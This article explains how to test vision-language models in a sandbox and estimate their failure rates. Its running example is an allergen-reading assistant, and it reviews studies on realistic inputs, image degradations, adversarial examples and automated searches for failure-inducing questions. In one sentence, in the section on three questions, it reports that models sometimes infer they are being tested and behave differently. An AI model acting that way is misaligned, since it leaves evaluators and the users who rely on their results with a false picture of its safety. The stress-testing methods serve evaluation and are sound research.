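# Testing multimodal AI models with realistic inputs in a sandbox, and estimating their robustness from the failures

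## What a sandbox test measures

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio, video or computer screens. The best-studied kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book on VLMs, outlines how the model turns pixels and words into a joint representation, and how a large language model reasons from that representation to a response. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and find faults in the screens of software.

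Developers and outside testers want to know before release how a multimodal model will behave on the material its users will send. Much of their evidence comes from a sandbox, a controlled setting where they can run the model without affecting real users or systems. A sandbox can be as simple as a folder of photographs, each with a question and a known answer, or as elaborate as a simulated kitchen for a robot. Engineers of aircraft and driverless cars rely on simulation partly because real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

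A shopper with a nut allergy photographs the back of a packet and asks a phone assistant whether the product contains nuts. The assistant can miss an allergen that the label lists, which is dangerous, or report one that is not there, which needlessly stops the shopper from buying the product. The photograph may be blurred or cut off the end of the ingredients list, and the label may wrap around a jar. Such photographs are realistic inputs, meaning they could plausibly arise in ordinary use. A sandbox test runs the assistant on a collection of them without anyone relying on its answers to decide what to eat.

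People already use AI in this way. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI tools to describe images. About 37% said they would rely mainly on AI to check allergen information, and 69% to read a food label. One respondent recalled a tool that mistook canned pears for canned peaches, in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches.

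The labels themselves are hard to read. *HalalBench* (2026) sorted the errors that text-recognition software made on 36 samples of food packaging into failure modes, or describable classes of input on which a system fails for a common reason. Very small print was the most common, affecting 31% of samples. In 22%, the software merged words from translations printed side by side, and in 19%, curved surfaces distorted the text. The software was conventional, so these proportions may not carry over to VLMs, but a VLM on a shopper's phone has to read the same packets.

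### Three questions

Suppose the assistant reads a jar label in the sandbox and leaves out the sesame. A tester may want to know only whether this failure can happen. One example is enough to show that it can, provided the label lists sesame, the photograph shows it legibly, and the error came from the model and not from the test software. Corso and colleagues call the search for such an example falsification. The tester does not need to know how often shoppers photograph jars. A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence, since the failure may occur on inputs the tester did not try.

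A tester may instead want to know which of two models does worse, or under which of two conditions a model does worse. This requires a matched comparison, with the same photographs for both models, or the same labels flat and curved for one model, and the same scoring throughout. The absolute scores may be wrong because sandbox photographs are easier than shoppers' photographs, but the order may still be right if the sandbox inflates both scores about equally. Rank agreement is the extent to which sandbox and real tests put models or conditions in the same order.

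Even a comparison between models holds only for a stated set of inputs. *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population.

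The most demanding question is how often the failure will happen in use. To answer it, a tester needs the operating distribution, meaning the inputs the deployed model will receive, weighted by how often each occurs. The sandbox must also have fidelity, which means reproducing the deployment conditions that affect the model's behaviour. Most pre-release tests fall far short of both requirements. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, names three obstacles: test suites cover too few of the ways people use a model, testers pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

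A tester who can estimate how often a system fails can also answer easier questions, such as whether it fails at all. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that using its method to map where a system fails, and how likely each input is, also finds individual failures and lets the tester identify the most likely one. A single counterexample doesn't show how often the system fails.

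### The failure rate

The failure rate is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the model fails. As a formula:

failure rate = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible input *x*. *p*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is the next input the model receives, and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model fails on it. For the allergen assistant, an input is the photograph together with the shopper's question.

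Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) stated this formula for ordinary software in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. The programs they considered always gave the same result on the same input, so *f*(*x*) was either 0 or 1. A VLM may answer the same photograph differently on different runs, so *f*(*x*) can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Engineers usually call *p* the operational profile. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) interprets the formula's result as the proportion of failures that would eventually be reached if independent inputs kept arriving forever. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies the same idea to classifiers that receive users' uploaded photographs, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies it to a neural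 network that looks for no-entry signs from a taxiing aircraft.

Testers can't estimate *p*(*x*) for each photograph, because the same photograph almost never appears twice. Frankl and colleagues concede that even a crude approximation takes developers considerable effort. Testers can instead divide the inputs into groups, multiply each group's share of real use by the model's failure rate within the group, and add up the products.

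Results from Garg and colleagues show how much a model's overall failure rate depends on the share of flawed inputs. They ran four VLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people and checked whether the captions identified the product. The best accuracy was 98% on clean photographs and 75% on those with blur, bad framing or another flaw. A model with those scores would fail on about 4% of photographs if one in ten were flawed, and on more than 13% if half were. The dataset can't be used to estimate the share of flawed photographs in actual use, because Garg and colleagues kept only photographs on which at least four of five raters agreed that there was a flaw, or that there was none.

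The formula also shows when two assistants can be compared without knowing the operating distribution. If one assistant fails at least as often as the other in every group of photographs, its overall failure rate cannot be lower, whatever the shares. If it fails more often on jars but less often on blurred packets, which assistant has the lower overall rate depends on what shoppers photograph.

The sum doesn't account for severity, so a missed allergen and a false alarm count equally. Frankl and colleagues treat all failures alike for simplicity, but note that the same analysis can be applied to only the failures of a given severity. A tester of the allergen assistant could therefore calculate a separate rate for missed allergens.

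### Why a list of failures gives no rate

Testers who want to find failures choose inputs they expect to break the model, rather than drawing inputs as users would. Let *v*(*x*) be the probability that the tester's method selects input *x*. The share of tests that fail is then close to Σ *v*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), which Frankl and colleagues call the detection rate. A good search makes this rate as high as possible. It uses the same *f* as the failure rate but weights inputs by *v* instead of *p*. Unless *v* is tied to *p*, they write, the detection rate "bears no necessary relation" to the failure rate in operation.

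*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an early automated search for failures. The search began with pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but that a widely used text encoder represents almost identically, such as "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". A language model described the patterns in these pairs and wrote new pairs to match. Image generators erred on 80% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. The 80% measures how well the search worked, but a user of the same generators might see such an error every day or once a year, depending on how often a word like "few" matters in their requests.

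A list of failures alone gives even less information, because it omits the inputs on which the model succeeded. Its length is also a poor guide to the failure rate, since hundreds of entries may come from one rare kind of photograph, while a single entry may represent something shoppers do constantly. In principle, the probabilities of the listed inputs add up to a minimum failure rate. But the probability of any exact photograph is practically zero, so this minimum is useless until the tester can say what class of photographs each entry represents and how common that class is.

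The one legitimate way to estimate a failure rate from a search is to reweight its results. If the tester recorded the probability *v*(*x*) with which the search drew each input *x*, kept the successes as well as the failures, and knows the probability *p*(*x*) of each input in operation, then weighting each result by *p*(*x*)/*v*(*x*) can give an unbiased estimate. Most testers who search for failures in multimodal models don't record *v*(*x*).

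### Realistic inputs and pixel-level attacks

A pixel-level attack starts from an image that the model handles correctly and uses an optimisation procedure to alter the pixels slightly until the model errs. A person usually sees no difference. Researchers often call the result an adversarial example, although *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) defines the term more broadly as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Under that definition, small perturbations are one restricted kind, and an attacker could also use an input that looks ordinary, such as a sticker with a misleading word.

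How much an input that causes a failure adds to the failure rate depends on *p*(*x*), the probability of that input. In ordinary use, optimised pixel patterns add almost nothing, because a shopper's camera doesn't produce them by accident. Price stickers that hide half the allergen list add more, because shops produce those by accident every day. A fixed distribution describes attackers' inputs badly, because attackers choose them in response to the model.

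Resistance to pixel-level attacks does not guarantee good results on realistic inputs either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and supplies the image-reading component of many VLMs. The versions with extra training against pixel-level attacks did worse than standard CLIP on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. They also did worse on a set of unaltered but difficult photographs, classifying only 34% correctly, compared with about 90% for people. The 34% does not estimate accuracy on photographs in general, because the set's compilers kept only images that an earlier classifier got wrong. The study tested the image-reading component with small add-ons for each task, so complete assistants might perform differently.

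### Robustness and average accuracy

In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST adopts a standard definition of robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Hornischer (2026) uses a more exact account from the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, in which robustness is the stability of one thing under specified changes to another. A claim that the allergen assistant is robust is therefore incomplete without a statement of what stays stable (for instance, the share of allergens found) and under what change (more blur, curved labels, a new language). A robustness estimate is a number, reported with its uncertainty, for how well a model maintains its performance across a stated range of inputs.

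Models with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied everyday degradations such as blur, rain, compression and rotation to the images in two question sets. On the more visual set, two open models from the same family, InternVL3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-14B, answered 86.3% and 86.6% of the questions correctly with clean images. Of 42 mild degradations, 64% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point, compared with 88% for the larger model. How robust a model appears also depends on the measure. Among the nine models in the main comparison, Molmo2-8B had the highest share of harmless mild degradations but also the largest single drop in accuracy, nearly 34 points.

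A model can be stable under degraded inputs and still perform poorly. On the harder set, which tests professional knowledge, no degradation lowered Molmo2-4B's score by more than 5.6 points, but the model scored 32% without degradation.

Newer models show a similar spread. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) asked models which lettered position on a shelf held a named product. Qwen3.8-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna answered 93% to 94% of the questions correctly when the shelf was shown from the front, and 92%, 89% and 85% respectively when it was shown at an angle. Each score is based on 72 questions, so the best and worst scores at an angle differ by about five answers, too few to rank the three models with much confidence.

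### The steps of the work

A tester first chooses seeds, which are starting inputs with answers the tester trusts, and makes altered copies of them called variants, such as the same label with more blur or from a steeper angle. The tester runs the model on these in the sandbox, often with a search procedure that proposes further variants where the model looks weak. An output that looks wrong is a candidate failure. It becomes a confirmed failure once the oracle establishes that the output is wrong and the input is valid. The oracle is the human or automatic procedure that decides what the right answer is and whether the model gave it. The tester then groups the confirmed failures into failure modes and repeats the runs to see how consistently each mode recurs. The tester can calculate a failure rate and its uncertainty only after these steps, using weights from the operating distribution,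 and can then compare the result with what happens in real use.

Most of the evidence on these steps concerns still images and text, with much less on audio and video. Some of the best evidence about frequency comes from text alone. Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how new models would behave, but excluded every conversation with a file attachment because of technical limits.

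## Choosing and collecting realistic inputs

Before collecting inputs, a tester has to decide what the test is for. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which asks whether a system is reliable enough under its expected use. Difficult photographs from almost any source will do for debug testing, but for acceptance testing the tester first needs a written description of the operating distribution, to know what to collect and how to weight the results.

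### Writing down the operating distribution

The document can be a short table of input groups, with an estimated share for each. For the allergen assistant it might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group of photographs | Share | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat packet, one language, legible | 55% | 45–65% | Pilot log |
| Flat packet, one language, blurred or cropped | 20% | 12–30% | Pilot log |
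| Jar, tin or bottle, one language | 15% | 10–22% | Pilot log and sales data |
| Any packaging, several languages | 8% | 3–15% | Sales data |
| Anything else, such as menus | 2% | 0–6% | Guess |

The tester also states who the users are, what counts as one input and what counts as a failure. Zhao recommends adding a date, the known gaps and the changes that should prompt an update. For the allergen assistant, a launch in another country would be one such change.

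The choice of what to count as one input can change the result considerably. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's initial descriptions of their photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but it answered 22.2% of follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. A profile that counted each photograph and its description as one input would leave out the follow-up questions, where the app did much worse.

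Tables of this kind grow quickly. Three levels of lighting, three classes of phone, four languages and five shapes of packaging make 180 combinations, so a log of 500 photographs would hold fewer than three per combination on average. The tester cannot safely estimate how common each combination is by multiplying the separate shares, because the factors are related. For example, people who take photographs in dim kitchens also get more blur. It is usually better to keep only the factors likely to change the failure rate. Packaging shape is a good candidate. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two reading aids for blind people recognised every word on flat printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

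The tester must also be able to assign an input to its group without knowing the right answer. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models that read chemical hazard statements from images of web pages. They grouped the substances by how many hazard statements the official record lists, but acknowledge that nobody could sort a log of incoming requests that way without the record. "Labels that list sesame" would be a poor group for the same reason, but "labels on jars" would be usable because anyone can recognise a jar.

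For shares estimated from a log, Tunctürk and colleagues give a range:

lowest expected share = *m* / (*s* + *M*)

highest expected share = (*m* + *s*) / (*s* + *M*)

Here *M* is the number of logged inputs, *m* is the number in the group, and *s* sets the weight given to the tester's ignorance before seeing the log. With *s* = 2, three photographs of jars out of 20 give a range of 14% to 23%, and 75 out of 500 give 14.9% to 15.3%. The second range is far too narrow to represent all the uncertainty. It leaves out the chance variation in which photographs entered the log, which alone adds about three percentage points either way, and it is valid only if the log came from the right users. Tunctürk and colleagues did not apply the formula to their own example, where they declared shares of 20% and 80%.

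The shares need to be more precise when the failure rate differs more between groups. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Moving ten percentage points of use from one set to the other would change overall accuracy by about 3.6 points. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the smaller group's share vary from 5% to 35% in the hazard-statement example, the range for the failure probability of three models voting together widened only from 2.6 to 3.8 points. More test results would have narrowed that range more than a better log would have.

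### Sources of inputs

The operating distribution tells the tester which inputs to look for, and the tester still has to get them from somewhere. The main sources differ roughly as follows:

| Source | Realism | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged traffic | Highest, for the users who produced it | Cheap to gather, expensive to label and protect | Existing users and the existing product |
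| Failures reported by users | High | Low | Omits errors that users don't notice |
| Photographs on which models fail | Real images, unusual selection | High, because people must check the answers | Exaggerates failure |
| Standard degradations | Varies | Very low | Rare conditions count as much as common ones |
| Generated or edited images | Varies | Low per image, plus checking | Depends on what the generator draws well |
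| Staged scenes | Real objects, artificial behaviour | High | Limited to what the tester thought of |

Logged traffic is the most direct evidence of what people send. Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, studied 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which people uploaded images to Microsoft Copilot. A language model labelled the capabilities each conversation required. The most common was recognising things in an image (12,095 conversations), followed by applying knowledge (7,226) and reading text (7,136). The counts for all ten capabilities total less than the number of conversations, even though Ye and colleagues report that 74% of conversations needed more than one capability, so the counts are safer to read as a ranking than as shares. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of at most 50 words, without access to the images, so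 their data can show what people ask for but not how dim or blurred their photographs are.

A log from a different service may describe different users. In *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of 230,000 conversations from a platform where people compare models, most questions required reading text and many were homework. *Clio* (2024), an analysis of how people use the assistant Claude, found that one public collection of chatbot conversations contained more attempts to test a model's abilities and limits than Claude's traffic did. Shoppers are unlikely to behave like the users in either collection. A smaller sample from the right users may be a better guide. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), blind and low-vision people asked 80 questions. The researchers classed about half as evidence-based, such as whether a loaf of bread contained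 fibre and how much.

A pilot can record the photograph, the conversation and the circumstances together, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did for 551 uses of their app. But a pilot can also mislead. Their participants had all used such apps before, and the study ran from October to December, when some were travelling for the holidays. One participant contributed five entries and another 62, so pooling the entries gives the second person about twelve times the influence of the first. That is reasonable for a claim about photographs but not for a claim about the typical user.

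User reports cost little to collect and concern real failures, but users can report only what they notice. Participants in the same study rated the app's answers 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness, yet 34.6% of its follow-up answers about text and graphics contained at least one invented detail, often as hard to spot as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. A blind shopper cannot easily discover that the assistant missed sesame on a label, so users may be less likely to report the most dangerous failures.

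Another source is the questions people ask each other. *NoteVQA* (AllSpark Team, 2026) started with 5.24 million posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese image-sharing platform, and kept 252 questions about photographs, or roughly one per 21,000 posts. The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 52.8% correctly. The photographs came from ordinary life, but the selection did not preserve how often each kind occurs. Automatic filters removed posts with poor images and questions whose answers would not cover at least three substantive points. The team then rewrote the questions to remove revealing terms, ran a model ten times on each question to gauge difficulty, and balanced the set across topics. Removing poor images probably makes the test easier than real use, and removing simple questions probably makes it harder, but the final score does not show which effect is larger.

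When no log covers a group, the tester can stage inputs for it. For the allergen assistant, that could mean buying fifty jars, photographing each with several phones under fixed lighting, and taking the right answers from the manufacturers' ingredients lists. But the person taking the photographs knows where the allergen list is and takes more care than a hurried shopper. Volunteers using their own phones take more natural photographs but rarely cover everything. *IndicVisionBench* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge about India, obtained 615 usable photographs from volunteers. Because several regions had too few, experts added 3,502 images from the web, aiming for about 100 per state or territory. Equal numbers make it easier to compare regions, but a tester who wants a national rate would have to reweight the regions.

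Image generators can fill gaps more easily, if someone checks their output. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the best generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, produced a correct image 54.8% of the time on a set of generation tasks that students had chosen because chatbots failed at them. Ordinary requests are presumably easier, but a tester who asks for a label listing sesame still has to confirm that the label lists it. Editing a real photograph, for example by adding a price sticker, leaves less to check because most of the image is unchanged.

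### Photographs collected because models fail on them

A natural adversarial sample is an unaltered photograph, usually paired with a question, that people find easy and models find hard. *NaturalBench* (2024) was an influential attempt to collect such samples in bulk. It started with a public set of captioned photographs and looked for pairs in which CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images with text, matched one photograph with the other's caption. This gave about 2,000 pairs, and annotators discarded about 800 in which one caption could describe both photographs. ChatGPT then used the captions to write questions with a different answer for each photograph. Two annotators answered every question, with "unanswerable" as an option, and *NaturalBench* kept a question only if both chose the correct answer.

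Each test consisted of two photographs and two questions, and a model earned a point only by answering both questions correctly for both photographs. This scoring penalises a model that ignores the images. A model that always says "yes" gets half the individual answers right but never all four, and random guessing earns the point about 6% of the time. People earned it 92.1% of the time, GPT-4o 39.6%, and OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the results, 55.1%. GPT-4o got 81.6% of individual answers right, so its failure rate was 18% counted by answer and 60% counted by test. Neither figure estimates how often it would fail in use because, although the photographs were real, no user had asked the questions, and the pairs were chosen because they had confused earlier models.

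Santelmo and colleagues asked students on a graduate AI course to submit questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots had got wrong around October 2025. They removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that were too hard for people, which left 235. About 43 of these combined an image with text and required a written answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% on these image questions and about 83% on the text-only questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% and about 84%. The two models' scores on the image questions differ by only three or four questions, which is weak evidence that one is better.

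Santelmo and colleagues also report large improvements from one generation of models to the next. Part of the improvement may come from how the students chose the questions. They picked questions that models available in October 2025 had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage compared with later ones. A tester who compares an old assistant with a new one on failures collected from the old one will have the same problem.

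### Standard degradations

A program can degrade thousands of existing photographs in minutes, whereas collecting new ones takes people. The correct answer usually stays the same after the change, and the tester can give every model the same degraded images. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) built an early suite of altered inputs for models that handle images and text. It altered images in 17 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. It altered text in 16 ways, for instance with typing errors, synonyms or a passive construction. The team tested 12 models on five tasks and measured the drop in score as a share of the score on clean inputs.

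Models that did better on clean inputs did not always do better on degraded ones. In a test of matching photographs with captions, the model TCL scored higher than CLIP on clean photographs, 563.8 to 533.7 on a combined scale, without extra training for the task in either case. Degrading the photographs lowered TCL's score by 24% on average and CLIP's by 6.5%, which put CLIP ahead. Zoom blur was the most damaging image alteration overall. It occurs when the lens zooms during the exposure, which probably rarely happens when people photograph food labels.

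Saxena and colleagues, whose 2026 suite the previous section introduced, extended the method to 49 kinds of degradation in 133 settings. They found that how bad an image looks is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model. On the more visual of their two question sets, strong darkening lowered average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels like frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. For some models, mild glass blur lowered accuracy more than strong glass blur did. This complicates the use of suites such as *BRUCE* (2026), which applies blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation to scientific images at rising severity, because a model may have no single level at which it starts to fail.

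The choice of seed images matters as much as the choice of degradations. Saxena and colleagues also ran the questions without images. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on the more visual set but by only 11.9 on the set that tests professional knowledge. If a model can answer without the picture, degrading the picture is a poor test of its vision. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) shows another effect of seed choice. Erol blurred 100 images that two compact models had both answered questions about correctly, and each model's accuracy fell by three points. The test isolates the effect of blur on easy images, but it excludes images that were already difficult, where blur may matter more. It also used too few images to show whether one model is more robust to blur than the other. A later section covers whether scores on degraded images predict scores on naturally poor photographs.

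### Possible, plausible and probable inputs

An input is possible if the assistant will accept it, plausible if someone could produce it in ordinary use, and probable if it makes up an appreciable share of the operating distribution. In the suite by Saxena and colleagues, inverting an image's colours and flipping it vertically each lowered accuracy by about ten points on the more visual set. Both inputs are possible, but a shopper's camera would hardly ever produce either. A price sticker over part of the ingredients list is plausible, and slight blur is probable. An average over all 133 settings gives inverted colours the same weight as one level of motion blur, so it can't be used to estimate performance in use.

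Zhao illustrates the difference between plausible and probable with a classic study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A tester of the allergen assistant could work for months on strange photographs without noticeably changing what shoppers experience. The case for concentrating on common inputs is weaker when a rare failure could be fatal. The tester may then reasonably collect more examples of the rare input than its share of real use warrants, provided the final calculation corrects for it.

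### Checking realism

When inputs are degraded, generated or staged, the tester needs evidence that they resemble real ones. The simplest check is to mix them with real photographs and ask people which are real, or how natural each one looks. People are good at spotting an impossible shadow or a nonsensical label, but they judge one image at a time, so they can approve every photograph in a set without noticing that all of them show jars in daylight. They may also overlook differences that affect a model's output, as the results for mild glass blur suggest.

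A second method replaces the human judges with a classifier trained on some of the real and artificial images and tested on the rest. If half the test images are real and the classifier is right only half the time, it has found no usable difference, though a stronger classifier or more examples might reveal one. High accuracy is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be relying on something irrelevant, such as the image generator's file compression. And if the real photographs came from the wrong users, passing the check shows only that the artificial images resemble those users' photographs.

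The tester can also measure how far each input is from real data. A neural network converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs, and the tester flags inputs whose embeddings are far from those of every real example. The result depends heavily on the method. Ye and colleagues used two detectors to estimate what share of image conversations, represented by their text summaries, fell outside the range of text-only conversations. A detector based on nearest neighbours flagged 76%. The other flagged 8%, 20% or 30%, depending on a setting for the expected share of outliers. A distance check can also reject real but unusual inputs, such as the first handwritten allergen card that anyone sends.

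As Zhao warns, similar embeddings don't establish that two inputs ask for the same thing or that users would plausibly send both. Qiu and colleagues used embeddings to check their altered sentences. If a sentence's similarity to the original fell below a set threshold, they altered it again, up to 100 times, before discarding it. But two sentences can have almost identical embeddings and different meanings, like the pairs that Tong, Jones and Steinhardt used in their search for failures.

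None of these checks shows how often an input occurs. Zhao proposes judging an operating distribution by how well it predicts failures. The tester sets aside some data from real use, forecasts the failures in it from the sandbox results and the estimated shares, and compares the forecast with what happened. If two versions of the document give different shares for jars, the tester keeps the one that forecasts failures better. Zhao presents this as a research proposal and has not yet tested the full procedure.

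## Searching for inputs that make the model fail

Running the model once on each input in a trusted set and counting the errors works poorly for rare failures. If the allergen assistant misses sesame on one label in a thousand, a tester who photographs labels at random will use nearly all of the test runs on labels that the assistant reads correctly. A search instead uses the results so far to choose the next input.

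### The search loop

Suppose the seed is a photograph of a jar whose label lists sesame, and the assistant reads it correctly. A search program makes fifty variants by turning the jar, dimming the light, adding blur or rewording the question. It runs the assistant on each one, scores the results and keeps the highest-scoring variants. It then adjusts and combines those to make fifty more, and continues until the assistant misses the sesame or the budget runs out.

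After the first round, the program uses scores to choose among variants. The simplest score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. But if the assistant reads all fifty labels correctly, every variant scores 0 and the program has no basis for choosing. A graded score, such as the share of listed allergens that the assistant missed, can show that blur affects the assistant before it misses the sesame.

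A search program can also score highly without finding useful failures if the score leaves out something the tester cares about. If only wrong answers count, the program can black out the label. This guarantees a wrong answer, but the tester learns nothing from it. Designers therefore subtract points for inputs that are invalid, unrealistic or far from the seed. If the score doesn't reward variety, the program tends to repeat the first kind of change that causes a failure.

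### Training a model to ask harder questions

In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to VLMs by training one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write questions that a larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, would answer incorrectly. The questions were about photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes.

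Each round starts with a photograph and one of 24 abilities, such as recognising colours, counting or reading text. The generator writes several questions about that ability, drawing on eight styles that include paraphrases, negations, misleading hints and hypothetical changes to the scene. The target model answers them, and a judge scores each question 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right, and −1 if nobody could answer the question from the photograph. The researchers pair the highest-scoring question with the lowest-scoring one and train the generator to prefer the higher. Because both questions in a pair concern the same photograph and ability, the generator learns which wordings cause errors, not just which photographs are hard.

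The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge and asked it for each label five times. They accepted the majority label if at least four answers agreed and the model reported high confidence. Otherwise, a person decided. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones, the two matched in 88% of the confident cases and 61% of the rest. Roughly one in eight of the labels used for training without human review was therefore probably wrong.

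After four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%. The team also tested GPT-4o, with people marking its answers. It got 34.5% of the trained generator's questions wrong, compared with 7.6% of the questions it had written itself and 6.7% of those written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model about ten times the generator's size. People judged only 7.75% of the trained generator's questions unanswerable, so bad questions don't explain the difference. Most of the gain came from training rather than from the list of styles. Giving the untrained 72B model examples of the styles raised GPT-4o's error rate on its questions to only 14.7%. Taking the examples away from the trained generator lowered the error rate on its questions to 31.3%.

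Some questions are answerable, but no user would ask them. For example, one recurring failure involved counting the cars in a picture if 20 more were added. Another was a tendency to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. This matters more for the allergen assistant because a shopper would naturally ask "Does this contain nuts?", but the search gives both failures equal value.

### Rewarding variety

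Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used a similar arrangement but rewarded the question writer for variety as well as for errors. Their reward for each question, slightly simplified, is:

reward = *a* × (*new content* + *new wording*) × *V* × (1 − *C*) − *b* × (1 − *V*)

*V* is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if it isn't, *C* is 1 if the target answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* and *b* are constants. An invalid question loses *b* points, and a valid question that the target answers correctly scores zero. If the target gets a valid question wrong, the question scores higher the less it resembles earlier ones.

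The content term is one minus the similarity between the question and the closest question the target has already got wrong on the same photograph. The wording term is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words. If nine recorded questions begin with "How many", the next one gets a tenth of the full wording bonus.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, and a second copy of the same model, the target, answered them. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, judged the questions and answers during training. The target got 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrong, against 32.2% for the untrained questioner and 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, did the marking for these final figures. Crowd workers agreed with 80%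 of its judgements of validity and 75% of its judgements of failure, so the exact rates are uncertain. The comparison between methods is more reliable, but only if Gemini's errors affect all of them equally, and they may not, because the trained questioner's longer questions may be harder to mark.

Jain and colleagues then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed:

| Reward includes | Share of valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of opening words | Distinct skills tested |
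|---|---|---|---|
| Validity penalty only | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Validity penalty and new content | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Validity penalty, new content and new wording | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |

The questioner without the variety terms had the highest success rate but found the narrowest range of failures, because it kept reusing a few templates that worked. Success rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these searches.

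During training, the questions also shifted from asking directly about large objects to describing objects indirectly, for example by their texture or their position relative to two others. Under the validity rules, questions were not supposed to combine several parts, yet Jain and colleagues count as a success a question about a traffic light to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Their verifier seems to have applied this rule loosely. A shopper is unlikely to identify a jar by its position relative to two other objects, so some of the later failures may matter little in practice.

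### Changing the image and the text together

Both these methods mainly change the question. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) used a tool called MoST to search over changes to the image, the text, or both. *VLTest* (2026), covered in the next section, also looks for joint image-text failures.

The task was to draw a box around each named object in a photograph. The image changes included blur, compression, fog, snow and small cut-outs. The text changes included typing errors, synonyms, words that sound alike, and irrelevant text before or after the instruction. Each candidate was a list of numbers between 0 and 1 giving the severity of each change, and the search limited their total so that it couldn't set every change to the maximum.

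MoST scores every candidate on three measures. The first is how well the model's boxes match the correct ones, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The other two are how much the image differs from the original, measured pixel by pixel, and how much the text differs, measured using embeddings. An evolutionary algorithm keeps candidates that offer a good trade-off among the three, mixes and mutates their severities, and tests the results. Each generation has 50 candidates and the search runs for up to 100 generations after the initial one, so a single photograph can take up to 5,050 model runs. The search stops early if it finds a candidate with an overlap of 0.25 or less and sufficiently small changes.

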